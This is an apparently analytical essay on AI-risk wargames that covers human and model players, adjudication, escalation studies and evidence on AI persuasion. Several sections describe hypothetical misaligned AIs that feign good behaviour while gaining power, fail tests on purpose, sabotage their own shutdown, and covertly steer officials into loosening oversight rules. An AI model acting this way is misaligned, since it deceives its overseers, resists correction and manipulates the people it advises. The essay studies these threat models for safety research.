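A second turn written in advance can also determine how well a policy performs. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed company, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, the government has some leverage over the company. In the second, a rival releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government cannot control it in the same way because its weights are public.

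Any concessions the officials won from FlowGPT's developer are now worth much less, however well they negotiated. Officials benefit from learning that a plan can depend too much on one company. But the rival appears in every session because the writers put it there, so the exercise provides no evidence about how often such a rival would appear in time to spoil a real agreement.

### What a report of an exercise should record

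RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, from the 1990s, set a good example by presenting the instructions from its exercise materials in full, so an outsider can check what the players knew and which options they had. When an exercise uses a fixed crisis, the report should also include the second turn and any changes between runs. Ideally it would publish the notes too, with names removed, because the findings depend so much on how analysts interpret the notes.

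CSER counts five versions of Intelligence Rising, including an online game, a tabletop game and an educational board game. A report on a game like this therefore needs to include, as well as its name, the rules the group used, how many rounds it played and what the facilitator told players about winning.

For each contested action, the report should give the action as the player declared it, the odds, who set them and why, the roll, and any consequences the facilitator added. The reason for the odds is the most useful part and the easiest to leave out. "China fails to steal the model, 30%" is hard to dispute on its own. If the facilitator adds that the company had moved its model to an isolated network, a security expert can say whether 30% is too high. The report should also list actions that nobody resolved, like the coup in The Endgame.

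Avin and colleagues end their games by revealing anything the facilitator had kept hidden, and they ask players to record their disagreements with the facilitator's rulings on actions. A report could print those disagreements next to the rulings. Even better, a second facilitator who does not know what happened could read the declared actions and estimate the odds that each would succeed.

Small differences between facilitators can compound quickly. Suppose an AI player has to succeed at three things to take over: escaping from its company, acquiring computers and avoiding detection. One facilitator gives each step a 30% chance if the previous ones have worked, and another gives each 60%. The AI would take over 2.7% of the time in the first facilitator's game and 21.6% of the time in the second's, eight times as often. If each facilitator ran a single session, the AI would probably fail in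 both, and they wouldn't find out how much they disagreed.

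## How can a person play an AI smarter than any human?

Someone playing the president can draw on what real presidents have done, but nobody has ever met a superintelligence. Adler, who played the AI in the session around the conference table, admitted, "I'm not actually a superintelligence." He thought a real one could probably come up with better plans than any of his. The gap widened during the game because his character became more capable every half-hour.

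An exercise therefore has to grant the AI abilities that nobody in the room has. If the facilitator grants too little, the AI may lose only because a human was playing it, but granting too much amounts to deciding that the AI wins.

### Adler's game

A facilitator from the AI 2027 team ran the session. The players could reach endings other than the scenario's two, and they hoped for a peaceful one.

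Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values. Like the AI 2027 team, he believes nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as we want, so the first powerful ones may or may not share human values, and the dice reflect that uncertainty. His roll meant he had to put the AI's survival first in a conflict, though it didn't make the AI evil.

That instruction leaves a lot for the player to decide. Suppose the company says it will retire the AI and replace it with a stronger one that has the same values. If the player thinks of the successor as the same AI, the AI can help build it, but if the player thinks of retirement as death, the AI has a reason to sabotage the project. This choice isn't decided by dice, so the whole game could depend on one person's view of what it means for an AI to survive.

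Each round also made the character better at training more powerful AIs. A misaligned AI in this position has little reason to rebel early, because it gets stronger every round without doing anything suspicious. So a sensible player stays helpful and waits, unless someone is about to shut the AI down or change its values. The other players therefore can't infer much about the AI's alignment from good behaviour in the first few rounds.

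Adler says the role gave him an interesting perspective on trying to succeed as a misaligned AI. That perspective is useful for finding weaknesses. If one person can work out in an afternoon how to get past a company's safeguards, a superintelligence probably could too, provided the facilitator was right that the plan would work. But when a human player fails, the safeguards may be good, or the player may have missed something a smarter AI would see.

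### Choosing the AI's goals

A person can pursue goals they don't hold, so goals are the easiest part of the role to play. Some AI Futures Project sessions draw the AI's goals from a distribution that includes misaligned goals, aligned goals and mixtures of the two, so the other players can't be sure whether the AI is misaligned. If it were misaligned in every game, experienced players would demand a shutdown in the first turn.

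In the variant with a worried Chinese government, the AI badly wanted power but accepted some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly looked for blatant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway. The AI also wanted to follow its developer's written rules, so the group used OpenAI's actual rules, the Model Spec, as a reference. The AI put principles such as human rights first, followed by obedience to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets from whoever deploys it. When a power struggle broke out inside an American company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and wrote that prompt.

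Written rules like these don't make the player any smarter, but they give reasons for the AI's choices that the group can check afterwards.

The odds of drawing a misaligned AI largely determine how often the humans win. Suppose they win every game with an aligned AI and a fifth of the games with a misaligned one. If the AI is misaligned in half of the games, the humans win 60% of them. If it is misaligned in 80%, they win 36%, even though they play equally well. A group that reports how many of its games ended in a takeover should therefore also report the odds it used.

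### Granting abilities nobody has

An AI's abilities are harder to play than its goals. The facilitator can raise these abilities on a timetable, for example by announcing that the AI is now better than any human hacker. The player can then name an aim, such as copying the AI to a computer abroad, and the facilitator assumes that the AI pursues it competently.

The players in Washington made a similar assumption when they judged their position at the end. According to *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, they expected the AI to expand its power through hacking, social engineering (manipulating people into giving it access), or "something we'd never even think of".

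A person playing the AI can reasonably say that it would succeed at something without knowing how. In the same way, a museum director can believe that professional thieves would get past one sleepy guard without knowing how they would do it. The comparison is limited, because the director has heard about many burglaries and there is no record of superintelligences attempting takeovers. Intelligence also helps a lot with some tasks, such as finding a flaw in software, and hardly at all with others, such as making concrete set faster. If the AI player announces a secret robot factory, the facilitator can assume the design is brilliant and still ask where the electricity comes from and whether anyone would notice the trucks supplying it.

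Organisers could also give the player advantages that stand in for intelligence. A novelist can write a detective who solves a murder in seconds, because the novelist chose the murderer and had months to plan the clues. In the exercise, three people could work on the AI's moves together, or the AI player could have extra time between turns. Organisers could also simulate an ability to predict people by showing the player the other teams' secret orders, but this is probably too generous because it would make the AI's predictions perfect.

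A facilitator can also tell only the AI player what the AI can really do. The other players then have to rely on what the AI shows them and on whatever tests their characters run, and the AI can fail a test on purpose. This is closer to a real company's position. But nobody can object to an implausible ability until the debrief. The facilitator should at least write the abilities down before play starts, rather than invent them when the AI needs them.

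### One AI or millions?

Most exercises have one person playing the AI, which makes it natural to treat AI as a single character. After the China game, one reader objected that this was unrealistic. The reader expected most of an AI's goals to come from its system prompt and the software around it, with the developer's written principles acting mainly as limits. If so, a single model could produce thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with different goals, and an exercise that represents one to four of them would leave out nearly all of that variety.

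Daniel Kokotajlo replied that computing power is very unevenly distributed. In that game, the AIs running in OpenAI's data centres all had essentially the same system prompt and worked towards the company's goals. They made up 20% of all AIs at the start and a little over half at one point. The five largest groups held about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. Kokotajlo thought it reasonable, as a first approximation, to model one to four factions plus many minor AIs that could cause trouble or give warnings.

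Kokotajlo's reply works for a contest over resources, but less well if the minor AIs matter because of what they know. A small company's AI with almost no computing power could matter a great deal if it noticed sabotage, told a journalist and was believed. The 90% figure also applies only to the game, so it doesn't establish how concentrated computing power will be in reality. The game let the public use the most advanced AIs during one phase. This didn't change the outcome much, but a player thought it might have if there had been a pause.

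The number of AIs also affects whether a rogue one has competent opponents. When the players in Washington unplugged every AI they could find, they also removed the systems that might have competed with the one that had escaped. The participant who described the session sees a dilemma, since people might need other AIs to fight a rogue superintelligence, but that could mean racing to hand power to systems they don't fully understand.

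One person can play several AIs, and in the China game AIs with different system prompts often came into conflict. But a single player knows what all of them are planning, so none of them can really deceive another. If the exercise is meant to explore whether AIs would conspire or betray one another, it needs at least two AI players who can keep secrets.

### Language models as players

Language models could play some of these unfilled roles. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) described Snow Globe, an early system for wargames in which players can attempt anything they can put into words. *Snow Globe* (2025), an article published by the CIA, described pairing six human players with AI agents that each had a set temperament.

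A model can also play a government that nobody in the room knows well. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University, describes a game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. A Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort, and the allies had to decide what it was doing there. The prompt made the model weigh Russia's priorities, its institutions and the risk of escalation before each response. Using a model is an easy way to replace a missing expert, but officials who know Russia well still have to judge whether it is a good replacement.

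The strongest argument for using model players is that they are cheap enough for researchers to repeat a game many times. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports 3,604 completed games about sovereignty over Greenland, with 108,120 recorded actions. If an outcome happens about half the time, ten games measure its frequency with a standard error of 16 percentage points, while 3,604 independent games bring that below one point. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that automation could also open wargaming to groups that can't afford it. CSIS also worries that designers who choose the wrong opening scenario will draw flawed lessons. For example, China always wins if the game begins with China fully mobilised and the US out of position. With model players, a designer could try dozens of different openings.

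However, all those runs would measure only how the models behave, and the Greenland study did not have people play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did compare people with models. In that study, 214 national security experts played a game in 48 teams, and the researchers gave the same game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, three OpenAI models that are now old.

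The teams advised the US president during a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Whatever a team recommended, the weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team had to plan what to do next. For the comparison, one language model simulated a whole team, including its discussion.

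| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by experts (of 21) | Aggressive in move two after an aggressive move one | Aggressive in move two after a de-escalatory move one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

Which model looks most human depends on the measure. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but GPT-4 came closest to their tendency to stay restrained after a restrained first move. A match means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and the actions that didn't match could be the ones that matter. For instance, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

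In the simulated discussions, players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to debate. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Describing everyone on the team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no statistically significant difference to the actions chosen. A designer who ran a hundred games, each with a different president, would therefore learn little about how much personality matters in a crisis. The researchers expected better models to improve the discussions, and having a separate model play each person might also help. Designers can check this by repeating the pacifist and sociopath test with whichever model they plan to use.

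### Are model players too aggressive?

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and at the same time privately chose an action, which could differ from what they announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

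Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that made a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war was rare, and Gemini was the only model to choose it, which it did once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action, which became all-out war under a rule that randomly escalates some actions to represent accidents.

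GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently when a game had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It rarely used nuclear weapons in the open-ended games but did so in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves could explain some of the effect. Still, the result should worry anyone who uses models as players in an exercise based on AI 2027, where everyone knows that superintelligence is a few turns away.

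League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. In two versions of the game, the players set their own agendas and avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict turned nuclear.

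League and Dawson report another explanation for models' aggression, from Panda and Reddie's *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), which attributes it to training text that contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson suspect the game's objectives instead, but they ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their game also let players write their own moves, while Payne's offered a menu. League and Dawson want researchers to run many controlled games that change one thing at a time. Those games should also vary the wording, because *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) notes that a model's answers can shift with how a question is worded.

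In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that language models will ever play matrix games the way professionals do. Players in these games argue for what their actions achieve. People bring grudges and preferences to a game, and they forget things. Sentinel treated forgetting as a defect when its players overlooked important possibilities. Cohen considers it part of what makes a wargame human, and thinks a model that remembers far more than any official is less realistic as a result. Both have a point, because a real president forgets things too but has staff to remind them.

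Cohen's prediction about what models will "ever" do is too confident. The argument doesn't rule out a model that imitates forgetful people well, and the failures she describes may not last. But the designer still has to show that the imitation works.

### Language models as adjudicators

A model that adjudicates has more influence than one that plays. If a model playing China makes a bad move, the other players can respond to it, but everyone has to accept a bad ruling as a fact about the game's world. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and classified games partly by how much creativity they allow players and adjudicators. Exercises that let players try anything have the greatest need for quick rulings, but they also give a model the most freedom to make things up.

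In a position paper, Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists five ways such games can fail, all of which are easy to picture in an exercise about AI:

- **Decision laundering:** an official wants to seize an AI company, and presents a model's preference for seizure as the finding of a neutral simulation.
- **Adjudication opacity:** the players learn that their treaty collapsed, but nobody can find out why the model ruled that way.
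- **Role collapse:** the hawkish general and the cautious diplomat start giving the same advice.
- **Escalation-through-adjudication:** a player orders a naval patrol, and the model turns it into a battle.
- **Failure of strategic imagination:** the model keeps producing the moves that people usually write about.

Matlin argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This seems right for policy, but it would be excessive for a classroom game whose players know the rulings are rough. Faculty at the Army War College discuss students' moves with help from a model, so people can at least overrule a strange result. Contrary Research leaves the rulings to an AI game master, so its players would benefit from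 seeing the reasons for each one.

### A model in the AI's seat

A language model may be better suited to playing the AI than to any other role. Cohen's complaint that models don't behave like people matters much less in that role, and a model can consider hundreds of plans between turns. Matlin and colleagues expect AI to eventually surpass human experts at strategic planning. That would remove the difficulty Adler describes, at least for characters no smarter than the model playing them.

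But *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* cautions that a model playing a president reproduces how its training data expects presidents to behave. For a rogue superintelligence, that data includes science fiction and published scenarios, so a model playing the AI in an AI 2027 exercise might just act out AI 2027. A human player could still ask a model for 20 ways to escape from a data centre and have a security expert reject the ones that wouldn't work.

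Matlin thinks open-ended wargames should be used today to stress-test the models that might influence real decisions. An organiser could give a model the values that Adler rolled, have the company announce a shutdown, and see what the model does. If the model sabotages the shutdown, that shows it can devise such a plan. The result is weak evidence that the model would sabotage a shutdown outside the game, because the organiser told it to put survival first.

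## What do players conclude about AI persuasion, and does measurement support them?

In the AI Futures Project's game, the humans easily won the variant with a worried American government, but the AIs easily won the variant with a worried Chinese government. A player who took part in both concluded from the China game that the AIs could in effect take over the world by advising people, even early in the game, when they were very good at persuasion but not yet superhuman.

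If this player is right, an AI takeover could begin well before superintelligence, with an AI that does no hacking and breaks no rules. People usually imagine a takeover as the work of a superintelligence, probably with a weapon.

### How the AIs won

The American variant resembled the AI Futures Project's "Plan A" for a slowdown. The US would probably have won a race, so China had good reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future.

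In the other game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government found both an AI catastrophe and American dominance of AI unacceptable. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it, because they were afraid to oppose the US. There was no pause, so leaders on every side were soon dealing with very capable AIs.

The player first argues that past a certain level of capability, everyone who matters strategically needs an AI adviser. A president who negotiates without one faces a counterpart who has one, and a chief executive who ignores AI advice will probably lose to a competitor who takes it. Leaders who distrust the AI may therefore still consult it every day.

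The advisers then use any conflict between humans to advance their own goal. Conflict helps them because modest influence is more likely to change a close decision than a lopsided one. Suppose nine people vote on whether to give an AI more authority, and each independently has a 50% chance of voting yes. If their AI advisers raise that to 55%, the chance of a majority voting yes rises from 50% to 62%. If the advisers instead raise each person's chance from 20% to 25%, the chance of a majority rises only from 2% to 5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an AI could gain a lot from advising a divided company even if it isn't extraordinarily persuasive.

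The final and most original step in the argument is that the people whom the AI has influenced rewrite its rules to suit its values. For example, an AI might want power but still obey its developer's written rules and let its developer correct it. Such an AI is misaligned, but the rules keep it fairly safe. The head of the company might then ask the AI whether a rule requiring human approval is making the company lose its lead. The AI truthfully says yes and recommends an exemption. If the company grants it, the AI can do something it previously could not, without ever having disobeyed.

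The player concluded that developers should put more weight on keeping AIs open to correction, and especially on stopping them from unduly influencing their users. But the player was unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises, and knew of no really good tests of AI persuasiveness.

Few other players have written about persuasion in any detail, but scenario writers have had to take a view on it. In the ending of AI 2027 where the company slows down, a committee decides to lock the memory that copies of its AI share. One of the scenario's authors agreed that it was a good objection to say the AI would talk the committee out of this. He suggested that the AI might be excellent at research but poor at corporate politics, or that the committee might meet without the AI finding out in time. In the other ending, the AI gets what it wants through politics and persuasion.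 How persuasive the AI is can therefore decide which ending happens.

Alex Kastner, who contributes to the AI Futures Project, has described persuasion on a larger scale, by a superintelligence that nudges people all over the internet. It would learn each person's subtle emotional triggers and tailor its messages to them. Targeting whole populations this way would take quite different abilities from advising a president.

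### Why a game may make persuasion too easy

When the person playing the AI announces that the AI has persuaded the president to dismiss the head of safety, somebody has to decide whether it worked, even though nobody in the room has changed their mind.

If the facilitator decides, the answer depends mostly on how persuasive the facilitator thinks such an AI would be. Facilitators have the same problem with hacking, but a security expert at the table can at least ask which flaw the AI exploited and whether the company would have fixed it. Finding the flaw in an argument that nobody has made is much harder. Adler could not produce a superintelligence's plans when he played the AI, and could not have produced its arguments either.

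The person playing the president could decide instead, but would have to guess how a president would respond to months of excellent advice after hearing perhaps two minutes of ordinary advice from another player. Some players will give in because their character is supposed to be facing a brilliant persuader, or because refusing would hold up the story. Others will refuse everything because they know the AI might be misaligned and came to the session expecting it to manipulate them, a suspicion a real president might not share.

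So a game could make persuasion too hard or too easy. Too easy seems more likely in practice, because games tend to leave out failed attempts and their consequences. A real adviser who pushed to fire the wrong person might annoy the president, alert a rival or end up in a newspaper. In the game, these things happen only if someone thinks of them before the turn ends.

Using a real AI removes part of the problem. *Transcript of GPT-4 playing a rogue AGI in a Matrix Game* (Griffin and Riggs, 2024) describes a game between six human players, who represented social, national and economic powers, and an escaped AGI called ADA. The humans did not know that GPT-4 was playing ADA through a human operator who relayed messages. Players argued for and against each action, and an umpire adjusted the dice rolls accordingly, so GPT-4 could improve its chances by arguing well.

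However, it had to convince an umpire that an action would succeed, which is different from convincing a president to take it. In this kind of game, a good arguer gets better odds on every action, even building a factory, where arguing well would not help much in reality.

### Which kind of persuasion does the argument need?

An AI might change someone's mind in one conversation, influence a person who relies on its advice for months, or shift the opinions of millions. The player's argument depends on the second kind of influence. It doesn't require mass influence, since persuading a few dozen officials and executives may be enough. One good conversation would help only if the effect lasts until the leader makes the decision, or if the AI can repeat it.

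Researchers have mostly measured AI persuasion in single conversations, because those are the easiest to study. They also have some evidence about mass influence. Nobody has measured how a misaligned AI adviser affects a head of government over a year, so evidence about that has to come from experiments that resemble it in some respects.

### One conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. They were not told whether the partner was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

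The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each human group shifted people's ratings relative to the control group, but the AIs shifted them further:

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
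| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AIs in the second experiment only, and the other rows use all three experiments.

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, averaged eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, a coaching tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After two four-hour sessions with this tool, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

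The AI's lead over the coached debaters finally fell to zero (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6 points) when the researchers made it write messages about as short and as slowly as the debaters did. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the restrictions, it wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one.

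This suggests the AI won by providing more material rather than by understanding each person deeply. Under the handicap, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people largely couldn't tell them apart.

This evidence partly weakens and partly supports the adviser argument. The AI's advantage might largely disappear in a meeting with a president, because it can't speak 300 words in a second and the president already has staff who write long briefings. But even the handicapped AI matched some of the best debaters in the world. If every official can consult such an AI at any hour, it could influence many people who would never have hired a champion debater, whether to serve its owner's goals or its own.

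The relationship between claims and persuasion also suggests how much more persuasive AI could become. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasiveness against the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. Going from 12 claims to 37, about three times as many, added 4.2 points. If the pattern continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims. At the AI's usual length of 294 words per message and six or seven messages, 37 claims take up around 1,900 words, so 114 would take nearly 6,000. Few ministers would read that much in one conversation. A far more persuasive AI would probably need to do more than add facts, such as picking the one fact that matters to a particular person.

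In the fourth experiment, people talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. This shows that the AI could affect what people did as well as how they answered a rating scale. But the difference between the AI and the canvassers was under 15 pence per person, and giving away part of a £1 bonus does not show that someone would dismiss a colleague or weaken a safety rule on an AI's advice.

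Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A single conversation in January would therefore do little to help an AI secure a favourable vote in October. But an adviser could raise the subject again, and Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a topic for future research.

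In other experiments, AI has also persuaded people who talked with it. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models beat standard campaign advertisements, and Claude models were the most persuasive. Voters are harder to move on candidates they already know. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, a conversation of about six minutes moved American voters by nearly four points out of 100, which is still considerably more than a campaign video advertisement usually does. This smaller effect may better indicate how much AI could shift a president's firm convictions, while the larger effects on policy questions may be closer to its influence on a president with no settled view.

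### Mass influence

Although AI can persuade thousands of paid volunteers, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found very little sign of it persuading voters in the American midterms. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, if the campaign had texted 100,000 people, about 1,700 would have replied and between 170 and 340 would have stayed engaged that long.

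Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and seeing an AI-generated advertisement is different from talking with an AI. Tadepalli's example of foreign influence operations is more convincing. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

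Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful for a campaign but not revolutionary.

This evidence should lower confidence in Kastner's campaign, at least if the AI has to reach people through ordinary posts and messages. It is less relevant to an AI that controls what a social network shows its users, which Tadepalli deliberately leaves out. It has very little bearing on advisers, because a president who has asked for advice is already paying attention.

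### Eight weeks with an assistant

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closest to testing a lasting relationship. The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups had the ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

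Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated one question as a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert arguments shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 1-point estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

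This result is weaker evidence against the adviser argument than it first seems. The AI had a long relationship with people and had their trust, and it achieved almost nothing, but it rarely brought up basic income. The chatbot mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the covert group, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

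Lack of exposure explains only part of the weak result. Being in the covert group raised the chance of encountering at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the arguments affected only the people who encountered them, the effect on those people was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. This is double the original figure but only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People who were likely to give the chatbot more openings encountered more arguments but were no more persuaded.

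The arguments were also short. When the chatbot brought up basic income, the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. A passing remark about basic income to someone planning a household budget is not much like a briefing on whether to sign a treaty.

A smaller test within the same study is more relevant to advisers. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. They instructed it to present social media favourably to some people and to give others a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Here people raised the subject themselves, with an assistant they had been using for a couple of weeks, and it gave them slanted information, roughly as a biased adviser would when consulted by a minister. The effect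 was about half that of the open conversation, though the topics and comparison groups were different.

So the adviser argument probably requires less persuasive power than the games give the AI. The AI only has to give slightly slanted answers when people ask about subjects that bear on its goals. The social media test suggests that this can modestly influence ordinary people. Nobody knows whether it works on officials who have strong views, human staff and a lot to lose.

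Velez and colleagues also found a drawback that players might easily forget. People with the covert chatbot were a little more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and were less willing to keep using it. These differences were small, at most 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and both groups used the chatbot about equally during the experiment. But the differences appeared even though the chatbot was restrained, and a pushier one would be easier to notice.

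Whether it helps to notice AI persuasion depends on the alternatives. A voter can switch to another chatbot. A president can too, if a competitor offers an equally good adviser with different goals, and could also ask both the same question to see where they disagree. If there is only one leading model, asking a second copy of it doesn't really provide a second opinion. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could check whether a chatbot starts giving more political answers to the same prompts. This would work well for a product with millions of users, but less well for a classified system used by 30 people, unless someone inside the government runs the checks.

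### Forethought's four tiers

Linch (2026), writing for the research group Forethought, tries to put all this evidence together in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Linch sets out four levels of persuasive ability: the median human, the median professional at their own job, the best humans, and superhuman persuasion. A typical salesperson making sales is at the professional level, and Bill Clinton discussing politics in person is at the level of the best humans. Linch's best guess is that current AI is between the median human and the median professional.

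That may seem at odds with experiments in which AI beat world champions, but this is partly because Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include building relationships, hijacking attention, deceiving people and inventing new ideologies. Changing someone's view of a policy in 14 minutes of text is a small part of this. Linch also gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to be happening in the world than to experiments in contrived situations. Linch thinks the donation result overstates the AI's advantage because the sums were so small.

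This is a sensible way to weigh the evidence for most purposes, but it probably underrates AI as an adviser. AI's visible influence in the world depends on how well it persuades people who are listening and on how often people listen. If Simon is right, AI lacks visible influence mostly because people rarely listen. The adviser argument assumes that leaders are listening, so an AI could be below the professional level on Linch's broad scale and still be persuasive enough to influence someone who consults it every morning.

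On this scale, the player's description of the AIs as very good but not superhuman would put them somewhere around the level of professionals or the best humans. AI has already reached that level in short text conversations about policy, but its level at building a relationship with a suspicious official over a year is unknown. A facilitator who writes "very good at persuasion" on the timetable is assuming that AI has reached this level in both.

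### Could AI do more than the experiments show?

Experiments might understate how persuasive AI models can be, because researchers can't ethically let them lie about who they are, threaten people or exploit their private troubles. A misaligned AI might do all of these. Linch compares two results for GPT-4o. OpenAI had it write arguments like those on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and raters put it at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich then secretly used it on the forum itself, where it reached about the 98th percentile. Its personas included a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

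The Zurich study is a real warning about deception, but comparing its results with OpenAI's is a poor way to measure hidden ability. OpenAI's raters judged how good an argument was, while the Zurich researchers counted how often forum users said they had changed their minds. An AI that behaved identically in both settings might have received quite different scores. Unlike most ministers, the forum's users had also come to have their views challenged.

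Better evidence comes from experiments that deliberately tried to make models more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion raised the models' effect by up to 51%, and better prompts raised it by up to 27%. The 2026 experiments already used the most effective prompting strategy from this work, so their results already include the gain from prompting. If the full 51% gain from training carried over to the newer models, their shift of about 13 points would become nearly 20. But 51% was the largest gain the researchers saw, and the gain might be smaller for models that are already more persuasive.

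Persuasion may also improve more slowly than programming. A model can practise programming millions of times and learn immediately whether each program runs. To practise persuasion, it needs people or a reliable substitute for them, and good data on who changed their mind would be expensive to collect. Companies have records of enormous numbers of conversations, but these rarely show what users went on to believe or do. AIs could practise on one another, but they might mostly learn to persuade other AIs rather than people.

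The people in these experiments may also have been less persuasive than they could have been. Hackenburg and colleagues stopped them from pasting in prepared text, and the canvassers had to type to strangers instead of meeting them in person. Experienced negotiators or politicians might have done better, and a chief of staff whom the president has trusted for 20 years might do better still. A misaligned AI that recommends dismissing the head of safety may be competing with someone like that.

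The argument about hidden ability is a good reason not to treat 13 points as the maximum, but it doesn't establish what number a facilitator should use instead. A facilitator could reasonably allow for hidden ability by making the AI 50% more persuasive than it was in the experiments, but would need some other justification for letting it talk anyone into anything.

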